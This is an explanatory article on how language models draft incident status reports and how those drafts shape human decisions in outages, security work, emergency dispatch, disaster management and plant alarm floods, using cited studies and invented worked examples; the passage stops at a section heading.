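# AI-Drafted Status Reports During Incidents and Their Effect on Human Crisis Decisions

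## What incident status reports are and who acts on them

A status report is a short account, written during an incident, of what is happening, what people are doing about it and what they still need. People use these reports during software outages, cyberattacks, medical emergencies, industrial accidents and disasters because those with the authority to act are usually elsewhere. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft some of them.

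In a 911 center, one person may answer calls while another sends ambulances. Suppose a caller says that a man has fallen from a ladder and landed on a second man. The dispatcher, who did not hear the call, reads "Male, 60s, fall from ladder, conscious, breathing" on a screen and sends one crew. The dispatcher doesn't know that a second crew may be needed, because the person or software that summarized the two-minute call left out the second man. An engineer relies on a report in much the same way when deciding whether to take a payment service offline because a colleague wrote that some customers may be paying twice.

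Here, "responder" means anyone who must act on a report during an incident, whether a dispatcher, engineer, plant operator or incident commander. An alert usually comes before any report. It is a message, such as a smoke detector's signal or a notice about a login from an unusual country, meant to draw a person's attention to one possible problem. The status report then combines several such signs. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise, or raising its stated severity. A situation report, or sitrep, is the dated, attributed form of status report that emergency managers, aid agencies and armed forces use. Without the date and name, a reader cannot tell whether a newer report has replaced it or whom to call with a question.

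### Who writes and who reads

| Setting | Source of the alert | Writer of the report | Who acts on it | Where an escalation goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software operations | Monitoring software, customer complaints | On-call engineer | Incident commander, other engineering teams, customer support | The team that owns the failing part, then management |
| Security operations | Detection software | Security analyst | Security manager, the affected client or department | Senior analyst, then the chief information security officer |
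| Emergency dispatch | A caller | Call-taker, later the ambulance crew | Dispatcher, crew, hospital staff | Supervisor or supervising physician |
| Disaster management | Forecasts, sensors, media, partner agencies | Emergency manager or staff, as a sitrep | Elected officials, partner agencies, field teams | State or national government |
| Plant control | Process alarms | Control-room operator | Shift supervisor, field operators, the next shift | Plant management, emergency services |

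In software operations, the on-call engineer who gets the alert also writes the first status reports, opening a chat channel and posting updates there while still looking for the fault. In a larger outage, an incident commander takes over coordination. The commander usually doesn't work on the failing systems, and so knows little beyond what others post. Customers get a shorter, more guarded version on a public status page.

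Security work is organized similarly, but with more layers. A security operations center is a team that watches for attacks on its own organization's networks or, as a paid service, a client's. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in such centers, across 17 organizations. First-tier analysts do triage: they check whether alerts are real, rank them and discard the many false ones. If an incident is real, somebody has to write it up for the people affected. The interviewees found that work tedious. One engineer described analysts spending a lot of time filling in report templates and summarizing alerts, and another admitted that the quality varies because nobody enjoys the job. This tedium gives centers a reason to automate report writing first.

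Information is retold the most times in emergency medicine. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, drawing on the literature and interviews with 25 US ambulance clinicians. Dispatch staff enter what the caller tells them into a computer-aided dispatch system and pass the preliminary details to a crew by radio and a terminal in the vehicle. The crew forms a picture of the scene on the way, revises it on arrival, and hands the patient over at the hospital with a spoken report and an electronic record. At every handover, someone condenses what they know for someone who was not there. The paper lists crowded radio channels, small displays and unconnected hospital record systems as problems that can make this process fail even without AI.

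More than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) note in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*. The same person may therefore watch the feeds, write the situation report and act on it. For the study, published by Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, they held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 US organizations. Officials from jurisdictions of all sizes most often named situational awareness as their hardest task, and one county official complained of still "hand jamming" information together in 2026. Plant operators tend to get too much information at once, because their sensors already feed into one console and the alarms can all sound together, as they did before the 1994 explosion at the Milford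 Haven refinery in Wales.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises, which people in these settings often confuse. An emergency is serious and urgent, but professionals can prepare for it because it is of a recurring type. A crisis threatens the basic functioning of a society or system under deep uncertainty. This difference affects who can use a template. A report form for ladder falls can include a box for the number of patients because there have been thousands of ladder falls, but a form prepared before a crisis may leave out the fact that matters most.

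### What a responder needs to know

A report is supposed to give its reader what researchers who study pilots, operators and emergency crews call situation awareness. The usual definition, which has three levels, comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and Hou and colleagues apply it to ambulance work.

At the first level, perception, people notice the relevant facts, such as a patient's pulse, a downed power line or a radio call from another unit. They fail at this level when they miss something, such as a radio message that arrives while both hands are busy. At the second level, comprehension, they understand what the facts mean together. A paramedic can read every number on the monitor correctly and still not recognize that together they point to an approaching cardiac arrest. At the third level, projection, people judge what will happen next, for instance that the present treatment will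 not be enough or that the stairs will make it hard to get the patient out. Hou and colleagues treat projection as the level that separates experts from novices.

Failures of understanding are especially dangerous in a team because two people can notice the same facts, interpret them differently and not find out until their actions conflict. The literature therefore distinguishes team awareness, in which each member knows what their own role requires, from shared awareness, in which members have the same understanding of what their roles have in common. A status report mostly supports shared awareness. A dispatcher does not need the patient's blood pressure, nor does the hospital need the ladder's height, but both need the same count of patients.

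A report can be accurate throughout and still leave its reader at the first level. SAPEA gives the example of satellite images, which can show how far a flood has spread but not how many people it has cut off from clean water. "Flooding covers the eastern district" may be true, but an official deciding where to send water trucks needs to know how many people there lack clean water, and someone has to work that out.

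### What a machine takes over when it drafts

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. When asked to summarize a call transcript or a stack of alarms, it produces prose within seconds that is fluent even when it is wrong.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that can be automated, which are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated fully, partly, or not at all, independently of the others. They proposed the scheme to help decide which functions of a system to automate and how far, but it also helps show which part of the work AI drafting replaces. In the ladder case, speech recognition that transcribes the call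 automates gathering, and a model that condenses the transcript into a line on the screen automates analysis. Software that proposed "send one ambulance" would automate choice, and software that paged the crew without asking would automate action.

Under this scheme, a drafting tool automates analysis to a high degree and leaves the choice to a person. Organizations that adopt such tools tend to describe them this way, and the description is formally correct. Emergency managers in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops made it a principle that AI supports human judgment while public officials stay accountable for decisions. Security staff similarly told Thurner and colleagues that they wanted humans to have final responsibility for planning the response to an attack.

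Analysis here means settling what matters, so it can shape a decision that formally belongs to the dispatcher. The dispatcher is free to send two crews, but nothing in "Male, 60s, fall from ladder" suggests doing so, and the dispatcher may never consider it. The work changes as well. A call-taker who used to listen and type now reads and approves, which requires different skills and leaves a different memory of the call. Long before language models existed, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." Hou and colleagues cite one such change, the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who passively monitor an automated system detect its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves.

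The boundary between analysis and choice also doesn't hold very well in practice. A security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study proposed that a model compare each new alert with past ones, summarize it and recommend actions based on earlier responses. The analyst would receive the summary, which is analysis, in the same block of text as the recommendation, which is already part of choosing. An expert in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops imagined giving an AI tool the emergency plan and the latest situation report, then asking it for the day's critical tasks. If a model had also drafted that situation report, the person signing off at the end would have done neither the analysis nor the first pass at choosing.

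Practitioners disagree about how much further automation should go. One analyst considered automated responses to attacks too risky. Another thought delay the greater danger, because locking an account by mistake does little harm, since "the admin can unlock it the next day." That argument for speed depends on the mistake being reversible, so it needs more support before it can apply to ambulance dispatch, where failing to send a second ambulance in time cannot be undone.

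Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models like the four-stage scheme may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree that the models' predictions often don't match what observers see there. Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks toward the problems of real operating environments. The scheme is still useful for sorting tools by what they replace, but it is a poor basis for predicting how operators in a particular control room will behave once they have a drafting tool.

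### Automation bias

The main worry about leaving the choice to a person is that they may stop making it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when there is evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on output that is wrong. For example, a dispatcher sends the crew to Oak Street because the draft gives that address, although the map beside it shows the caller on Oak Avenue. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine flagged nothing. For example, a dispatcher doesn't send a second crew because the draft mentions one patient, although the full transcript, one click away, mentions two.

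The second patient's absence from the draft is a missing detail, which is a fault in the text. The dispatcher makes an error of omission by assuming that nothing else is wrong because the draft mentions nothing else. A reader who misses such a detail is not always biased. If the dispatcher had no transcript, no map and no time to call back, there was nothing to check the draft against, and the fault lies with whoever designed the work. Experiments on automation bias generally give people the means to notice the error, but live incidents may not.

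Security practitioners usually speak of over-reliance, which is a wider term. Thurner and colleagues defined it for their interviewees as excessive dependence on a model's output that may reduce necessary human oversight. An organization can become over-reliant by cutting the number of reviewers, even if no individual reader is careless. Conventional security work suffers from false alarms, but the interviewees said that as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about errors of omission, in which real attacks go unnoticed because the model did not mention them and nobody looked. The interviewees volunteered for a study of language models, so their perceptions are better evidence of what practitioners expect than of how often this happens.

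### How common the tools are

The most recent figure is for US emergency dispatch. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December 2026 that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. A center that is only evaluating a product may have seen no more than a demonstration, and its dispatchers are not acting on machine-written text. The figure also covers AI of every kind. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and only transcription is close to report writing. The share of centers in which a model drafts what a dispatcher reads during an emergency must be lower than 42%, perhaps much lower.

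PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026) asked individuals about their own use and found a lower figure. Of 1,975 public safety professionals in policing, corrections, emergency communications, fire and ambulance services, 22.8% had used AI to support operations. Half of the agencies using AI had no formal policy on it, though PowerDMS sells policy-management software and so has an interest in that finding. The two surveys are compatible because the first counts workplaces that are at least considering AI, while this one counts people who have used it at least once.

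According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), Seattle's fire department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023 without addressing a 2019 memo that warned the technology could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called for the department to suspend its use until there is a public evaluation. The warning about accents also applies to drafting tools, because if a call is misheard, the summary made from it will be wrong too.

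The available accounts of security and disaster work describe what people do but not how common it is. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that the center was testing language models for writing the text of its incident reports and was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later wrote that the tool was in production. Across the interviews, report writing ranked among the uses with both high impact and high feasibility, while most participants rejected models for core decisions such as detecting and analyzing attacks. The researchers interviewed only people with experience of language models, so the sample cannot show how many centers use them.

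Greenberg and Anderson found that sophisticated AI is not widespread among emergency managers, though many of their participants use language models to take notes, synthesize information and plan the response to an incident. Some use personal accounts and say they enter only public information. Officials whose organizations have not approved any model worried about this unofficial use, especially that less experienced staff would miss errors in the output and base recommendations on them. Such use is hard to count in surveys of agencies, and it means an official may receive a sitrep under a colleague's name with no way of knowing that a model wrote the first draft.

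## How a language model drafts a status report

A drafting tool collects material, selects what fits, retrieves background documents, adds instructions, generates text, runs it through checks, publishes it and later updates it. Facts can drop out or change meaning at any of these steps, and the finished report rarely shows where. In the following invented example, an online shop's checkout starts failing one afternoon, and these entries appear in the incident channel, the chat room where responders coordinate.

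| Time | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Checkout errors reach 8%. |
| 14:05 | An engineer asks, "maybe the 13:50 deploy?" |
| 14:09 | Rollback starts. |
| 14:15 | A colleague notes database lag that began at 13:40. |
| 14:18 | Errors are at 3%. |
| 14:20 | No data from Europe. |

A deployment releases a new version of the software, and a rollback restores the old one. A manager asks for a status report, and the model drafts: "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors. It has been rolled back and service is recovering."

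The draft states as fact a cause that the engineer only asked about. It omits the database lag, which began ten minutes before the deployment and might explain the errors just as well. It also treats the silence from Europe as good news. If European data stopped arriving before 14:18, the 3% leaves out European customers, and nobody knows whether they can pay. The draft also says more about the rollback than the channel does, which records only that it started. The engineer may still be right, because errors fell after the rollback began. But a manager who sees only the draft cannot tell that the cause is a guess, and has no reason to send someone to look at the database.

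| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Alarms, logs, chat, tickets, calls | Raw material in one place | Whatever people said or measured elsewhere |
| Selecting | The raw material | A portion the model can handle | Early or rare details |
| Retrieving | The portion, used as a search query | Runbooks, past incidents, manuals | Differences between this incident and similar ones |
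| Prompting | All of this, a template, an audience | One set of instructions | Facts that fit no field in the template |
| Generating | The instructions | The draft | Doubt, and who said what |
| Checking | The draft, ideally with its sources | Approved, edited or rejected text | Time, and good drafts that nobody reads |
| Publishing | The approved text | A message to readers | The link back to the evidence |
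| Updating | New entries and the last report | The next report | The fact that an old statement began as a guess |

### Collecting and selecting

Incident products draft reports from what responders have already written or attached. Xurrent's *AI Incident Summarizer* uses alerts, logs, notes and chat threads. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, drafts status updates from the chat channels linked to the incident and to the affected service. Datadog, a maker of monitoring software, can also add a transcriber to video calls. Without a transcriber, a tool would have no record of a call in which the payments team ruled out the deployment.

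Permissions further limit the material. According to Rootly's *AI summaries*, the tool uses a private incident's chat messages only if the organization's visibility setting covers them. Otherwise it works from the incident's formal record. In the checkout case, that record might contain the error rates and the rollback but not the engineer's guess or the colleague's note about the database.

Disaster reporting shows most clearly how much information a drafting tool can lack before it starts writing. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared professional situation reports on past disasters with reports that models wrote from English-language tweets posted the same day. For Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, fewer than one in five official figures matched any number in that day's tweets. Most of these matches were probably coincidences, since only 4 of the 25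 that Kumar checked by hand referred to the same thing. Even a better model could not have recovered the missing figures from those tweets. The tweets were a small sample of what people posted, and an incident channel holds far more of what its responders know, so the proportion does not apply to software outages. But a figure that nobody typed into the channel still cannot appear in the draft unless the model invents it.

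Selection is necessary because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of models for security analysis, describes one way around the limit. When an analysis runs past, say, 64,000 tokens, the software cuts it into segments. The model summarizes the first segment, uses that summary when it reads the second, and so on. This keeps some continuity, but if the first summary leaves out a detail that looked trivial, the model no longer has it when it reaches the fourth segment, where the detail may turn out to matter. For example, the model could easily cut a line about database lag at 13:40, when checkout was still working.

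Removing material can also be deliberate. In a 2024 post on its security blog, Google described replacing long stretches of code and logs with short tags, which saved room for more important facts and reduced the risk that the model would invent details. The tags showed that logs existed but not what they contained. Systems that receive many alarms at once also group or discard some before drafting begins.

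*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy representative lines, from abstractive ones, which are newly written narratives. An extractive summary of the checkout incident could still omit the database, but if it included the 14:05 message, it would keep the question mark. The draft above reads smoothly because it is abstractive, as are most drafts from language models.

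### Retrieval and grounding

A model's training data normally contains neither today's incident nor the company's internal manuals. In retrieval-augmented generation, software supplies some of this missing information by searching a library for passages related to the incident and adding them to the model's input. The search often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system for a large cloud company that retrieves system documents, explanations of alert rules and past incident tickets in this way. People also add reference material by hand. One participant in Thurner and colleagues' interviews gave a model the documentation for a device before entering the device's log file.

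Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe a more controlled design in *ARGUS*. ARGUS diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs an organization's programs across many machines, and posts its findings in the chat channel. For each alert it retrieves up to three runbooks (written procedures for known problems) and up to three similar past incidents. It scales every embedding to length one, so the product of two embeddings **a** · **b** equals cos θ, the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and ARGUS ignores past incidents below 0.55. The designers chose a cautious cutoff because alerts about unrelated faults share much of their vocabulary, and with only ten past incidents on file, one misleading match could distort the diagnosis. In the checkout case, a search might well turn up an earlier outage in which a deployment broke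 checkout. Even if the old report were entirely true, it could make today's guess look like a finding.

Grounding means tying each statement to a source that supports it. Retrieval alone is not enough, because a model can have the right document in its prompt and still write a sentence that the document does not support. ARGUS fetches current data through read-only connections to the cluster, its metrics, its logs and its messaging system, and its instructions also require numbered evidence for every factual claim and the word "Unknown" where there is no evidence. When a search for background documents finds nothing, the prompt keeps the heading and adds "(none available)" to make the model less likely to fill the gap. Under such rules, the 14:20 entry should read "Europe: unknown."

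*Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that bases its reports on counts. For each clue, the report gives the share of failed requests and the share of successful requests that contain it. In one example, a machine's address appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the success logs. Engineers can rerun the query in under 30 seconds, but they still have to work out whether that machine caused the errors or was only affected by them.

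If the draft included citations, "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors" would link to a message ending in a question mark. A reader who opened the link would see the problem at once, but a reader who trusted the claim just because it had a link would be worse off than with no citation. Citations would not reveal that the database lag is missing, because the draft has no sentence about it.

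Such gaps are hard to see even when a tool is carefully designed. One engineer interviewed for the ARGUS study recalled a real incident in which the tool correctly reported that a job could not download its software image. A cleanup rule in the company's Amazon cloud account had deleted the image. ARGUS was not connected to that account, and nothing in its report showed that this information was missing.

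### The template and the audience

The prompt is the set of instructions sent to the model with the incident material. *Lessons learned from building our first AI product* (Leadley, 2024) includes an early prompt from incident.io, which makes incident-management software. It instructs the model to write a summary "aiming for a non-technical audience" and gives it the incident's name, the current summary and the timestamped updates in order. Naming an audience changes what the model leaves out. FireHydrant's *AI-Drafted Status Page Updates* describes separate drafts for colleagues and outsiders, with plainer language in the external one. A model asked for plain language tends to omit details like database lag, whether or not the lag turns out to be the cause.

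incident.io later had the model fill in a form with four fields: the problem, its impact on customers, its causes and the steps taken so far. Only the problem was compulsory. Still, a field labeled "causes" invites an entry, and at 14:20 the only cause anyone has proposed outright is the deployment. The form has no field for what nobody knows yet. Xurrent organizes its summaries differently, under what is happening, what is affected and where the incident stands, and leaves the cause to a separate tool. That template would probably have kept the first sentence out of the checkout draft, though "service is recovering" could have survived.

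A template can also leave out finished work. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) compares two prompts for reports that brief someone taking over the care of simulated patients. One is for a report of everything known, including needs already met. The other is for a shorter report that focuses on outstanding needs and omits completed actions. The shorter report suits someone who only has to continue the work. But an engineer taking over the checkout incident needs to know about the rollback even after it is finished, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it caused the fall in errors.

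### Generating the text

The model now writes the draft, one likely token after another. Software operations has many accounts of errors that rise after a deployment and fall after a rollback, and in most of them the deployment was at fault. A sentence saying the deployment caused the errors is therefore a likely continuation, which is probably why the question mark disappeared.

Google's engineers had this problem with the second of their three prompts. The model tended to draw conclusions from hypotheses, and its summaries did not reliably keep to the latest updates. For the final version, they added two human-written summaries as examples and then saw almost no invented content, except when the input was short compared with the prompt. In those cases the model made up most of the summary, so Google's software stopped calling it for inputs under 200 tokens and left those reports to people.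 The six checkout entries on their own are well under 200 tokens, so that rule would have prevented the draft.

incident.io had a related problem. Its model sometimes added next steps of its own to a summary of what had already happened, and Leadley writes that a fix that might have taken 30 minutes took a day of trial and error. Both companies were using models that are now several generations old, so their experience shows which mistakes to look for and says little about how often current models make them.

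### Checking and acceptance

Before anyone sees the draft, ARGUS checks it for a minimum of evidence and sends it back for more work if any is missing. For a repeatedly crashing program, that minimum is its current state and its logs. The software also calculates a confidence label, because the model's own ratings varied between runs of the same scenario. If every data request succeeded and at least two kinds of background document contributed, the label is "Very High." If a few requests failed, it drops to "High" or "Medium." The label thus rates how completely the tool gathered the evidence it asked for, so a wrong conclusion from complete evidence would still be labeled "Very High."

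A person then usually decides whether to use the draft. Google's tool puts it into a text box, where the responder can accept it, change it or start again. incident.io's tool has buttons for accepting, editing and rejecting suggestions. Leadley reported in January 2024 that customers clicked a button on only 20% of suggestions and didn't respond to the rest. Of the suggestions they responded to, they accepted 63% as written, edited 26% and rejected 11%, so about 13% of all suggestions went out unchanged. The product has changed since, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

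The acceptance figures would not measure accuracy even if they were new, because a click on "accept" means only that a busy person found the text good enough to post. incident.io offered its suggestions to whoever had just posted an update, and in the checkout case this could be the engineer who suspected the deployment. That engineer would have little reason to object to a better-written version of their own theory. If the database turned out two hours later to be the cause, the draft would still count as accepted. An edit can mean that a number was wrong or just that a phrase was stiff. The 80 unanswered suggestions are the hardest to interpret, since some may have been wrong and others may have gone unseen in the chat thread where the product placed them.

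To measure accuracy, someone would have to wait until the cause was known, compare each statement with the record as it stood when the model wrote the draft, and list what the draft left out. Acceptance rates are popular because the software collects them automatically.

### Publishing and updating

incident.io's staff disagreed about whether a person should approve summaries at all. Before the feature existed, responders rarely updated a summary in the middle of an incident, and some engineers argued that a fresh one with possible mistakes was better than a stale one. The company chose approval, partly because its staff had noticed that people who get one unhelpful suggestion from an AI feature start ignoring all of them.

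Other products post updates automatically. Datadog publishes summaries of incident calls to the timeline and chat about every ten minutes, and Datadog's *Incident AI* describes a summary that appears when a responder joins the channel. PagerDuty can post progress updates every 15 minutes, listing only changes in fields such as severity, priority or the person assigned. The risks differ because a conversation summary draws on the participants' guesses, while a change of assignee is a recorded fact that leaves little to misread.

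Outside readers cannot scroll up to see what the engineers wrote. In September 2026, PagerDuty announced in *AI‑Powered Incident Communications from Slack in Early Access* that responders could draft and publish updates to external status pages from the chat program Slack. A customer of the invented shop who saw the checkout draft on such a page would have no way to learn about the database lag. Text can also lose its date and author when people copy it, and Kumar found that machine-written sitreps included such provenance less often than professional ones to begin with.

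Xurrent's summaries describe an incident as it stood when they were created and do not update themselves, so at 15:00 the checkout draft would still read "recovering" even if errors had climbed back to 8%. According to *Incident summaries with AI* (2023), incident.io suggested a new summary when there was enough information and the existing one was going stale. The model received the previous summary along with the new messages, which helps with continuity but can also preserve an early mistake. At the next update, "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors" would enter the prompt as the accepted account, while the 14:05 question might by then be hundreds of messages back.

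PagerDuty's method of posting only changes avoids repeating the incident's history in every update, but it can skip a post when nothing has changed. The reader then has to work out whether the incident is quiet or the tool has stopped working, as with the missing data from Europe.

### Designs that do more than summarize a chat

Reports on humanitarian crises draw on hundreds of documents instead of one channel. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a pipeline that writes these reports without human intervention and organizes them around questions. The software splits documents into four-sentence paragraphs and uses embeddings to group them by topic. One model writes questions about each group, and another discards any that are too political, too vague, too long-term or not about the country concerned.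 The system then searches the paragraphs for evidence and writes answers with citations. It uses the answers to write topic summaries, and a separate step writes an executive summary.

The pipeline also tries to repair wrong citations. For each claim, it compares the retrieved documents using the score

*s* = 0.8 × (word overlap between claim and document) + 0.2 × (similarity between question and document)

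and picks the highest-scoring document, provided that it clears a threshold. This finds the document that most resembles the claim, which is usually a good guess at where the claim came from. It does not test whether the document supports it. "The deployment caused the errors" and "maybe the deployment caused the errors" share nearly all their words. When human annotators checked 983 claims from the finished system, they judged 76.4% fully supported by the cited text.

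The executive summary draws only on paragraphs that the system used to answer its questions, so it cannot include a fact that no question covers. In a test on 200 questions, the filter dropped about a quarter of those that human reviewers would have kept. The pipeline reads only text, so it cannot use maps, images or tables. Decostanzi and colleagues tested it on more than 1,100 documents about 13 events. Humanitarian experts judged the results afterwards, so nobody was waiting to act on the reports.

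Responders need to decide what to do as well as know what has happened. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented a method for this at a security conference, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, in February 2026. Its output is a plan of action for a cyberattack. They first trained a fairly small model on 68,000 example incidents, most of them synthetic. During an attack, the software retrieves current threat intelligence, and the model estimates how far the response has got in six stages, from containing the attack to restoring service. It then proposes three possible next actions. For each action *a* in the current state *s*, the same model simulates what would follow, three times over, to estimate

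*Q*(*s*, *a*) = time the action takes + expected time to finish recovering afterwards

and the software picks the action with the lowest *Q*. On logs from 25 incidents in research datasets, the method averaged 13.46 time units to recovery, against 16.21 for the best of three much larger models from 2025. Without the look-ahead step, its own average rose to about 21. These units are not minutes. Each action counts as one unit, or two if it includes superfluous steps.

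The method makes the model compare alternatives, which no chat summarizer described here does. In the checkout incident, it might compare finishing the rollback with switching to a backup database. But the same model proposes the actions and simulates them, so if it had mistaken the missing European data for recovery, all its simulations would start from the wrong state. Hammar and colleagues prove that the comparison screens out useless actions if at least one of the three is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. They acknowledge that in practice neither the model's accuracy nor the size of the differences between actions is likely to be known, and they have not yet tested the method in a working security operations center.

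Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe their system for generating reports that give competing interpretations of the evidence. Each interpretation comes with a confidence level and a list of its assumptions, and human analysts are involved at critical stages. The humanitarian organization iMMAP has piloted the system in disaster and crisis settings. They report that it reduced cognitive overload but give no figures. For the checkout incident, such a report would list the deployment and the database lag as two possible causes, and include the missing European data among the things still to be found out.

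## Alarm floods and what grouping and summarizing remove

The six entries in the checkout incident arrived over 18 minutes, slowly enough for an engineer to read them all. A refinery or power station can produce hundreds of alarms in that time. In these plants, an alarm is an alert that requires an operator to act, usually because a measurement such as temperature or pressure has passed a set limit. Engineers were reducing and grouping alarms long before language models could summarize them, so there is some evidence on what happens when software selects which warnings a person reads.

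### When alarms become a flood

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach an operator within ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for chemical engineers, gives this definition and bases it on the industry's two main references, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. Because a flood ends at a lower rate than it begins, a rate that wavers around ten counts as one flood rather than many short ones. For a stable plant, the guide recommends an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator typically needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover.

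On July 24, 1994, lightning upset the process at Texaco and Gulf's refinery in Milford Haven. Staff then faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator that investigated. During that time, several operators missed liquid building up in a knock-out vessel, which separates liquid from gas. The vessel overfilled, and an explosion followed.

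Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, gives more of the regulator's findings. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood threshold. Looking only at urgent alarms would not have helped much, because the system showed most of its 2,040 alarms as "high" priority, including many that only gave information. HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms easy to tell apart and limiting alarms to a number that operators can monitor. It also advised against letting a plant's ultimate safety depend on someone responding to an alarm, and this would apply just as much to a plant with an excellent AI summary.

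Other industries have had worse floods. Campbell Brown (1997), in *Synopsis*, summarized a British engineering colloquium at which speakers compared their alarm rates. The table lists those rates with the figures for Milford Haven and for Longford, an Australian gas plant where investigators counted the alarms in a single shift.

| Setting | Figure given | Alarms per minute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
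| Process plants, recommended peak | 10 in ten minutes | 1 | IChemE Safety Centre |
| Nuclear plants, target peak | 6 a minute | 6 | Campbell Brown |
| Longford, one 12-hour shift | 8,500 | about 12 | Human Factors 101 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 25 | Human Factors 101 |
| Blast furnace, observed peak | 500 a minute | 500 | Campbell Brown |
| Nuclear plants, observed floods | 600 a minute | 600 | Campbell Brown |

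These figures are only roughly comparable. Longford's is an average over a whole shift, and the observed rates all date from the 1990s. But they show how much software would have to remove. Cutting the alarms at Milford Haven by three quarters would still have left about one every ten seconds. The nuclear floods would have needed a 99% cut to reach the target of six alarms a minute, a rate that would still count as a flood in a chemical plant.

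### What the older remedies hide

Suppose that two cooling lines serve a reactor. Pump A feeds line A, and pump B feeds line B. An operator gets these alarms.

| Time | Alarm (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 03:04 to 03:09 | Low oil pressure, pump B (11 times) |
| 03:10:02 | Pump A stopped |
| 03:10:05 | Low flow, line A |
| 03:10:09 | Low flow, line B |
| 03:10:21 | High temperature, reactor |

Both lines are failing, for different reasons. Pump A has stopped, while pump B is losing oil and slowing down. If the operator only restarts pump A, line B will keep failing. Four common ways of reducing an alarm flood could each make the separate failure on line B harder to notice.

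Priorities are labels that show an operator what to deal with first. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In the example, the stopped pump and the hot reactor would probably be high priority, and the low flow in line B might be low priority. An operator who has time only for the high-priority alarms will not read about line B, even though labeling leaves every alarm on the screen. Some systems also move low-priority alarms to a separate screen.

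Suppression keeps an alarm from sounding or appearing when a rule marks it as unnecessary. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* describes several such rules. One hides alarms that mean nothing in the plant's current state, such as low pressure during startup. Another keeps the alarm for a cause and hides those for its effects, so that "pump stopped" appears and "low flow" does not. The report uses "suppression" only when operators can still call up the hidden alarms, and "filtering" when they cannot.

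A well-written rule would hide only the low-flow alarm in line A, while a careless one that hid every low-flow alarm after any pump stopped would also hide the one in line B. Even the well-written rule hides useful evidence, since low flow in line A helps confirm that the pump has stopped and that its alarm is not a sensor fault. The same report describes a 1992 test by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, in which software hid the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators missed half as many of the unusual alarms as with a conventional display. One operator still objected to hiding the normal alarms, because their timing helps a crew understand what is happening.

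Shelving temporarily removes a troublesome alarm from the list. Operators usually do this by hand, but Campbell Brown recorded that software did it at Drax, a British power station. If an alarm sounded more than ten times in five minutes, the software shelved it for 20 minutes. Each time the problem recurred, the period doubled, up to 640 minutes, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. Under this rule, the software would shelve pump B's oil alarm at about 03:09, just before the operator needed it. Drax reduced the risk by leaving shelved alarms on the list in a different color.

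Grouping replaces several alarms with one. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a single alert appeared if any alarm in a group became active, and the individual alarms dropped to "information" status. By treating four duplicate sets of protection equipment together, engineers could cut 696 alarms to 233. With grouping and the station's other measures, operators got about 730 alerts a day instead of an estimated 6,500. But the operators gave grouping little support, and an international survey presented at the same colloquium listed "excess grouping" among the problems of alarm systems. If the invented plant had one "cooling fault" alert, it would light up when pump A stopped. When line B began to fail seven seconds later, the alert would already be on, and the operator might see no change.

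### What a language model does differently

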